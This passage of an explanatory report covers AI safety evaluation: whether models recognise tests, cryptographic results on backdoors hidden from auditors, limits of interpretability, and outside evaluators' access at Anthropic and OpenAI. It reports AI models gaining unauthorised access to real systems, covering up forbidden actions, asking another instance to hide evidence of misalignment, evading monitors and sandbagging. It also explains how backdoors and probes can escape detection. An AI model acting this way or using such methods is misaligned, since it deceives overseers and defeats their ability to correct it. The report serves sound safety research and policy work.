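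A probe that responds partly to wording can still help testers find unrealistic prompts. Nguyen and colleagues applied theirs to four collections of prompts that other researchers use to study deception. It classified every prompt about insider trading as a test, along with 94 per cent of those about sandbagging and 81 per cent of those that asked for role-play, but only 37 per cent of those in the fourth collection, AI Liar. They suggest that the AI Liar prompts are shorter and closer to real situations.

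### Making tests more realistic

More realistic tests could reduce the problem without access to the model's internals. WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Tests AI Controls on One Million Agent Tasks* (2026) reports that Gemini misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulations across 17 scenarios and the rate fell to nearly zero as the simulations became more realistic.

o3 showed the opposite pattern, behaving worse when it was not thinking about tests. One explanation, from an analysis of Gemini's reasoning quoted in the newsletter onexerxes, is that Gemini often took the artificial setting for a hacking puzzle to be solved by unconventional means, or for a simulation in which its actions had no consequences. It recognised that the situation was artificial but not that its conduct was being tested. In this case, *p* in the earlier formula was higher than *q*, so the tests overstated the danger.

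Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model behaves better whenever it notices something artificial, and they can't correct every result in the same direction. They need to know what the model takes the situation to be. Gemini's reasoning text showed this, so grey-box access was enough. If training had taught the model to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning text, evaluators might have needed its activations as well.

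Testers can make tests more realistic by using real conversations. OpenAI, for example, has a new model rewrite the last reply in past chats. No tester wrote the user's messages, so they contain no trace of a tester's style. This is harder with agents, because someone has to simulate the files, websites and other programs that the agent uses, and any flaw in the simulation could show the model that it is being tested. Past conversations are also unlikely to include the rarest and most dangerous situations. To test how a model responds to an attempt to shut it down, or to an order for uranium, testers usually have to invent the situation, and these were among the scenarios that Mythos Preview recognised as tests.

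## Can a danger stay hidden from someone who has the weights?

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, something in its weights causes that behaviour. An auditor with the weights could look for that mechanism without having to build a test the model doesn't recognise. They could also look for a mechanism someone has added, such as the unlocking procedure in the input-filter theorem. But cryptographers have proved that a dishonest developer can sometimes hide a flaw from anyone who reads the weights. Even when nobody is hiding anything, researchers can interpret only part of what a model contains.

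### What queries miss and what the weights reveal

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it use a secret key to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves the loan. The company could sell this service to the bank's customers.

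In their definition, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for programs that can only query the model. It is white-box undetectable if it also holds for programs that receive the model's full description, including the weights.

With only black-box access, the bank has little hope of detecting a backdoor. If one-way functions exist, a developer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier, whatever its design or training method. The backdoored model checks for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the secret key can produce. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

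The bank could not find such an application even with the weights. But the weights contain the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise. An auditor who recognised the check could reject the model without triggering the backdoor, which black-box testing could not reveal.

Having the weights does not help anyone detect a white-box undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors are possible in two kinds of small neural network. Each has a single hidden layer whose weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. A dishonest developer uses the agreed training method and data, and cheats only when choosing the random numbers. No efficient program can distinguish the resulting network from an honest one, even with the weights and the training data.

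One of the two proofs assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. The algorithm that Anthropic announced in November 2026 solves some lattice problems, so it is more relevant to this theorem than to the one about input filters. But the proof depends only on the hardest cases staying hard, so an algorithm for particular types of lattice would not refute it.

The other proof relies on the planted clique problem. Suppose that for each pair of people among 10,000, a coin toss decides whether they are friends, and someone then secretly makes 60 of the people all friends with one another. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether a network contains such a group.

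Both theorems cover a narrow class of models. Developers normally train every layer of a network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors would survive such training. The company activates the backdoors by adding the same secret pattern to every application, so a customer who compared one application before and after the change could add the pattern to any other.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), adds a more basic criticism of the lattice version, that someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than the company's own. So the key, though well hidden, gives the company no special power over the model. Without detecting the backdoor, an auditor could still show that the model is easy to manipulate, but an honest network of the same kind would be just as easy to manipulate.

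### Larger networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks of any design, provided the developer obfuscates them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can see how it works. The theorem assumes a powerful form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes any two programs of the same size and behaviour look alike. The version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text.

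The harmless model in this theorem is obfuscated too. An auditor can't tell it from a backdoored one, but could refuse to approve any obfuscated model. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have legitimate reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. For now the question is theoretical, because this kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for practical use.

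*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, by Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024), describes backdoors in transformers, the design behind current language models. A defender can't trigger these backdoors before release, even with full white-box access. This property is weaker than white-box undetectability, since an auditor might still notice the added mechanism. But researchers can't yet explain most of what an ordinary language model computes, so one more unexplained mechanism may not stand out.

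The theorem that Bogdanov and colleagues prove covers deep networks, under three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers and produces a much shorter list.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness of pixels.

The developer can then plant a secret pattern that changes any input without noticeably changing the output. For example, an image-screening system might treat two different pictures as nearly the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

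Even unlimited computation would not reliably reveal that the pattern exists, because the backdoored networks have almost the same statistical distribution as networks without a backdoor. If the first layer turns *n* numbers into *m*, the two distributions differ by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If it reduces a million numbers to 100, that bound is about 0.01, so even the best possible detector would be right only about 50.5 per cent of the time. This is much stronger than the 2022 result, which rules out only efficient detectors. But language models learn their first layer during training, so they do not meet the conditions.

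Two other groups have worked on image classifiers of the kind people use in practice. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, add a faint pattern to a finished classifier's last layers and cover it with random noise. On a standard collection of small photographs, their trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 93 per cent of the time. The classifiers lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy. Across all their tests, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12 on a scale where guessing scores 0.

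Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient program can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a copy of the original with similar noise added, assuming that a statistical problem related to planted clique is hard. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that the noisy original is not a naturally occurring model. The objection is fair, because developers do not usually add noise to a finished classifier, and the theorem does not rule out a detector that recognises the noise itself.

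Eggen and colleagues instead strengthen a direction the classifier has already learned, such as the one that separates two kinds of image. They tried five defences, and none removed the backdoor without making the classifier unusable. They conjecture that detection is intractable but have not proved it.

| Kind of model | Can a backdoor stay hidden from someone with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Small network with random hidden weights | Yes, if certain mathematical problems are hard |
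| Deep network with a fixed random first layer | Yes, even from a detector with unlimited computation, under further conditions |
| Obfuscated network or language model | Yes in theory, but the obfuscation is impractical |
| Ordinary image classifier | Nobody has proved it, except by comparison with a model that has added noise |
| Ordinary language model | Nobody has proved it, though a planted trigger can be impossible to find |

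### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't find a backdoor might try to destroy it with further training. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can prevent this, because any network has a version of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change at all under ordinary gradient-based training. However, an auditor would notice that fine-tuning had no effect and become suspicious.

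The bank could also control how the company builds the model. The white-box backdoors of 2022 depend on the company choosing random numbers dishonestly, so the bank could supply the numbers itself and demand proof that the company ran the agreed training. That proof would be outside-the-box evidence. This approach suits a bank that only rents computing power, but not one that also relies on the company to design the training.

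*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. The paper compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody has seen. The method relies on a known pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker does not control.

Suppose the true risk of a loan rises in a straight line with its size. The model gives a risk of 10 per cent for a loan of 20,000 dollars and 20 per cent for 40,000, so a loan of 60,000 should carry a risk of 30 per cent. If an altered application for 60,000 gets a risk of 2 per cent, the bank can ignore that answer and use 30 per cent. In practice it would infer the risk from each of many random pairs of other applications and take the median. The company can't corrupt most of these answers without making the model visibly inaccurate.

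Goldwasser and colleagues prove guarantees for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear formula or a polynomial, and for some rules about yes-or-no inputs, including rules that depend on only a few of the inputs. The conditions can be strict. In the basic linear theorem, if each application contains 100 details and the bank wants answers within 10 percentage points, the model must be accurate to within 0.005 points on nearly all applications. A second version relaxes this requirement if the errors in the true data are harmless noise.

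Nobody knows a comparable formula for the right answer to a question in ordinary language, so these theorems don't yet offer a way to clean a language model. But they show that knowing the task can help more than seeing the weights, since the method needs only black-box access.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether someone with the weights could at least detect a trigger when the model receives it. In their setup, the trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker then changes the model's answer to that input and very few others. The defender gets the model's full description and one input, and has to decide whether that input is the trigger.

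A defender with unlimited computation nearly always succeeds if the attacker has changed far fewer than one in *d* answers, where *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. The defender uses the model's answers to other inputs to predict what the original model would have answered, and raises an alarm if the actual answer differs.

With realistic limits on computation, a defence exists for every class of models that a program can efficiently learn from examples. For decision trees, the defence can take no longer than running one tree. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions that include indistinguishability obfuscation, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of moderate size. Large neural networks can imitate such programs, so a defence guaranteed to work for all large networks is unlikely. A defence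 might still work for the networks that ordinary training produces.

### How a reading of the internals can go wrong

Most flaws in a model are probably accidents of training that nobody has tried to hide, but an auditor still has to recognise them. Barez and colleagues point out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

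A probe detects whatever best separates the examples in its training data, which may not be the property researchers intended. If all the lies in the data come from conversations in which researchers told the model to lie, the probe may detect the instruction and miss a lie that nobody requested. The probes in the sandbagging game similarly reacted to double negatives. A flexible enough probe can learn even random labels. Researchers can check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and seeing whether it does nearly as well.

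Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, but they only approximate a model's activations. An auditor who studies their features won't see what the approximation leaves out, even if that is the part that matters. Barez and colleagues list several other failures: some features never activate, some duplicate others, and a second autoencoder trained from a different random start may find different features. The usual summary scores can also fail to show whether the features reflect anything the model has learned. Comparing the features with those from a network with random weights can help expose this.

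An explanation can also sound right but miss what a component does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. An auditor who relied on the description would misjudge what the neuron contributes.

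According to Barez and colleagues, one of the main risks of using interpretability for safety is false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding of the model. Interventions, such as switching a component off, can reduce this risk. Attackers and models under the wrong training pressure can also sometimes evade monitors that read activations.

### Are models becoming easier to read?

For several years, most researchers thought that studying individual neurons was a poor way to learn what a model computes. A neuron here is a unit that has a single activation and adds that activation, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, to the model's running calculation. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded both to cat faces and to the fronts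 of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated ones. Researchers built sparse autoencoders to separate these concepts.

Several studies from 2026 suggest that this step may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as autoencoder features do. In October, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He attributes much of the apparent confusion in InceptionV1 to flaws in its design and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary design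 improvements, with the same model size and training data.

Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in an open language model have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The essay presents its argument as a working hypothesis. The InceptionV1 result is striking, but it comes from an image classifier. A neuron with one main function could also have a rare second one, which might be the one an auditor needs to find.

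Cammarata's colleagues tested language models more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. To test sparsity, they used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which activates only some of its components for each token. They kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those components and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

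*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on prediction error to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token, and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so an auditor of a large model would have far more to examine.

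Average prediction error also reveals little about rare dangers. If a mechanism affects one text in a million, removing its neurons would barely change the average. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outsiders also don't know whether these results apply to the leading companies' private designs.

Shone and Dunlap measured what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. The same neuron could still do different jobs at different times, so this figure doesn't measure the same thing as Cammarata's 90 per cent. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented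 concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread out and still be readable.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models to detect harmful text, without using any labelled examples. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than trained classifiers. They were more useful for auditing. Methods that compared a fine-tuned model's neurons with those of the original found hidden behaviours from the weights, though this requires access to both versions.

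Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Based on the models' internals, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who tested only the models' answers could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

Anthropic is now concentrating on practical uses like these. Its interpretability team has shifted from mainly seeking a full account of how models work to research that could help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that black-box monitoring may be getting harder. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

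Lindsey writes that the team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. This work starts from a known action and looks for its cause. Certifying a model as safe is much harder because the auditor has no such action to start from.

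## How much access do outside evaluators get, and what would more access cost?

Anthropic's researchers have the weights of the company's models and can search them for the cause of a model's misbehaviour. Outside evaluators get only the access a developer grants, and most have had to judge models by sending prompts for a short time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

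A few organisations gained much more access in 2026. Early in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined a pilot in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, assessed the AI agents they used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave it more non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier evaluations. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs without the company's permission, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) adds that a red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, spent three weeks inside Anthropic.

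In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators access like that of an employee. OpenAI's agreements so far fall well short of this.

### Why the final model is not enough

During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model, called checkpoints. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the last one, shortly before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4, but those tests mostly measured what the models could do.

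Some of the worst risks may arise before release. Companies often use new models internally for a long time first, and a misaligned model could use that time to start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor's training. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every place the model runs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes both points and adds that a model may recognise a final test. It cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it.

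Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes similar incidents in four tests, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the internet. Even a perfect test of the released model would not have revealed this mistake, because it was in the setup of an earlier test.

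Early checkpoints can also help evaluators interpret a good final result. Suppose a model tries to evade its monitors in 4 per cent of tasks halfway through training and in 0.1 per cent at the end (the figures are invented). Training may have removed the tendency, or taught the model to avoid only the attempts that monitors catch. A test of the final model would give 0.1 per cent either way. An evaluator with the checkpoints and training records could see when the rate fell and what the developer had just changed. If it fell only after the developer began to penalise behaviour the monitors flagged, the result would be much less reassuring.

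METR (2026) raised this problem in its June assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because OpenAI had reported incidents in which a model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour. It believes a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle that concern.

Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes third-party "training-run assessments" of checkpoints, training transcripts, reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. These would complement tests of the final model, since people will still use that version.

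### What the EU's code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how the companies that sign it will manage serious risks from their models. According to *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint policy paper by Apollo Research and the auditing institute AVERI, the code's wording on access to activations, gradients, reasoning text and logits (the scores a model converts into output probabilities) concerns in-house evaluators. They should have "adequate access", which includes these items as appropriate.

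Charnock and colleagues explain that the Code calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access, information and time. This may mean best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process, but the Code does not specify what any of these involves. On this reading, a company could let its own staff examine activations, let outsiders only prompt the model, and argue that it had complied.

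Charnock and colleagues suggest a meaning for each term:

- Best practice would be black-box access with minimal information, which might be enough for a minor update.
- The state of the art would be grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with much greater abilities than the last.
- A more innovative process would be white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in abilities or a release that depends on the evaluation.

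They treat time separately, with a range from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Their interpretation does not bind regulators, but it would give companies and evaluators a clearer way to state what access they had agreed on.

### What evaluators ask for

Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to have, at minimum, the raw reasoning text, intermediate activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards. If a company steers its model to suppress awareness of being tested, outsiders should be able to do the same. More generally, they propose that outsiders get any kind of access the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works equally well.

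Parity is a reasonable demand because the company has already built the tools and judged them useful. But parity would do little at a company that never examines its models' internals, so the minimum list is needed too. The evidence for the items on that list varies. Fine-tuning revealed concealed abilities in the auditing experiments, while reading activations gave mixed results. Apollo and AVERI argue that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs. That may be true, but evaluators still have to interpret the activations correctly.

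Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) starts with a developer's safety claims, which evaluators should then verify or disprove. The follow-up, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026), lists four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls. The table adds the evidence that would help an evaluator check each claim.

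| Developer's claim | Useful evidence | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, reward signals, checkpoints | Mostly outside-the-box |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | Versions with fewer safeguards, fine-tuning, steering | From black-box to white-box |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of internal use, alarms from monitors | Outside-the-box |
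| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | Raw reasoning text, records of training that affected it, possibly activations | Grey-box or white-box, plus outside-the-box |

The third claim contains the word "never", so checking a sample can't establish it, just as it can't establish that a model never gives a harmful answer. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four in its cybersecurity tests. If an evaluator read a random million of them and found nothing, the whole collection could still contain up to about 1,400 incidents, at 95 per cent confidence. To verify the claim, the evaluator would need to search all the logs and know which uses of the model the logs don't cover.

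### The promises of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who would work inside the company, follow models through training and speak directly to employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team has six people, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

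On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for the first three. Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

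| Evaluator | Subject | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones; training data; test results; monitoring systems and what they flagged; some researchers |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own platform |
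| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints it can sample from; transcripts from training and tests; monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning text; selected tests; past transcripts; safety documents |

OpenAI also has a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, of its monitors.

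This is a large increase in outside-the-box and grey-box access. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, a total of 24 person-months. Transluce has six weeks. Only Goodfire's work centres on the model's internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is not an audit for the public.

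Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees (MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee without prior approval approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

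Conversations with staff matter because an evaluator can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists. An employee might mention a monitor that failed for a week, or an experiment that nobody wrote up. Employees may be less frank if the company knows which of them have spoken to evaluators.

Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo has also complained, with its head of research, Alex Meinke, saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". A finding about one part of one run would not support a general claim that OpenAI's training does not reward subversion.

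### Who decides what becomes public

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions under the October arrangement. It can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such delays are common for security flaws, where early publication could help attackers.

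Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to similar redactions, but cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside a company is to assess risks before release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the research teams, will receive the full findings, but the public will not.

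Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list its requests for further access and say whether OpenAI granted them. Readers will then be able to tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found none, or lacked the access to look.

### How internal documents affected METR's verdicts

In August 2026 Anthropic published a Risk Report with some material removed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But they based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public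 version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers reached this judgment without running any tests on a model. Someone with only the weights and the public report would not have had these examples, and might have trusted the monitoring more.

In November METR reviewed the same report's section on AI systems that automate AI research. This time it also had extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published a separate estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most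 of the evidence that METR had found most informative for this estimate, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Readers therefore have to take some of METR's conclusions on trust. But they know this, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

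The two reviews also show a weakness in the levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. Each higher level gives an evaluator both more access to the model and more information about the company. METR needed a lot of information and little or no access to the model, while an evaluator checking whether a model is sandbagging might need the opposite.

A review can also prompt a company to correct its account. METR (2026) published an original and an updated version of its review of Anthropic's February report because it expected Anthropic to change the public report.

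Preparing records for an evaluator can reveal incidents even before the evaluator reads them. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude attacked real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before, and found no others as serious.

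### The risks of letting more people in

A thief with a model's weights could run it without the developer's filters. De facto white-box access avoids handing over a copy of the weights, but it carries other risks. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who fine-tune a model or study its classifiers learn how to get around its safeguards, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. A dishonest evaluator with access to a version that never refuses requests could also use it to plan a cyberattack.

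Security at the leading companies may already be poor. EconoTimes relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems are highly vulnerable to state hackers. People worried about theft could see this as a reason to keep access narrow until security improves, but it also suggests that a few vetted evaluators on company devices would add little to the existing risk.

Even output probabilities can reveal trade secrets. A model's last step multiplies *h* activations by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each prompt produces a list of 50,000 scores, but all the lists are mixtures of the same *h* patterns. If *h* were 3, an evaluator could reproduce every list by combining three of the lists. By collecting enough lists and counting how many are needed to reproduce the rest, the evaluator learns *h*, which is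 a good clue to the model's size. Converting the scores to probabilities hardly affects the count.

Evaluators may also unintentionally carry knowledge from one company to another. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff can't forget what they learned at one when they work with the other. OpenAI's rules for embedded evaluators include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. Strict versions of these rules could make evaluators hard to find, because few people are qualified.

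More access also takes staff time, because employees have to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors. A long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint a liaison and follow common standards, so that it doesn't have to negotiate every evaluation from the beginning. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least 1 billion dollars over five years on building capacity for evaluation, which smaller developers could not afford.

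### Can evaluators stay independent?

Anthropic says that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they examine. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, which gives it a further reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

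Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides its devices and workspace. The lack of payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI also approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and will help decide whether a larger assessment goes ahead in 2027. Transluce therefore still has a reason not to offend OpenAI if it wants to return. Financial auditors have a similar problem with the companies that hire them.

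Evaluators also have their own interests. Apollo, for example, argues for embedded evaluators and is one itself. Its arguments may still be right, but companies and regulators should not let evaluators decide on their own how much access they need.

### Access and evidence

An evaluator can have excellent access and still learn little. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, makes this objection in its title. The auditing experiments support it. In the sandbagging game, the auditors had probes that pointed to one of the sandbagging models, but they did not trust the probes. In AuditBench, the automated auditor did worse with some tools that read activations than with chat alone.

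Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Embedded evaluators' tests are especially hard to repeat, because if they find a problem in an internal checkpoint, nobody outside the company can run the same test to confirm it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to a model after a newer version replaces it, which would at least let a second team check the first team's work.

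Apollo's approach of starting from claims is a partial answer. If a developer states in advance what it believes about a model and what evidence would disprove it, it is harder for either side to present a friendly visit as a successful audit. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. So far, the agreements cover what evaluators may see in much more detail than what a company must do if evaluators find something alarming.

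The objection is a good reason not to treat access as an achievement in itself, but it doesn't justify withholding access. Even with highly skilled staff, METR could not have reached its November conclusion from the public report.

### Which remedies have companies tried?

| Remedy | Purpose | Tried with outside evaluators? |
|---|---|---|
| Work on site, with company devices | Keeps weights and documents in the building | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
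| Interfaces that run an evaluator's analyses | Give results without revealing the weights | In part: Transluce can use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models |
| Confidential computing | Hides the weights from the evaluator, and the tests from the company | Not yet practical at large scale |
| Secrecy agreements and redaction | Protect trade secrets | Yes |
| Pooled or government funding | Makes evaluators less dependent on the company | No settled system exists |
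| Legal duties to provide access | Stop companies from refusing | Only in general terms, in the EU's Code |

Having evaluators work on site is the most practical remedy for now. Charnock and colleagues point out that other industries already use supervised document rooms, temporary accounts and logs of every file a visitor opens. But the company runs the evaluator's computers, so it may be able to see what the evaluator is investigating and prepare for it.

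Interfaces give evaluators the de facto white-box access described at the beginning. The developer would have to limit what an evaluator's program can return, since an unrestricted program could send back the weights a few at a time.

Confidential computing would reduce the need for developers and evaluators to trust each other. It runs the developer's model and the evaluator's tests together in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer. Neither side can read the other's input, and only the agreed results come out. But Charnock and colleagues judge that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and enclaves currently require everyone to be online at the same time. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, could let a company prove that it ran an agreed test on a particular model and got the reported result, without revealing the weights. The proof would not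 show that the test was a good one.

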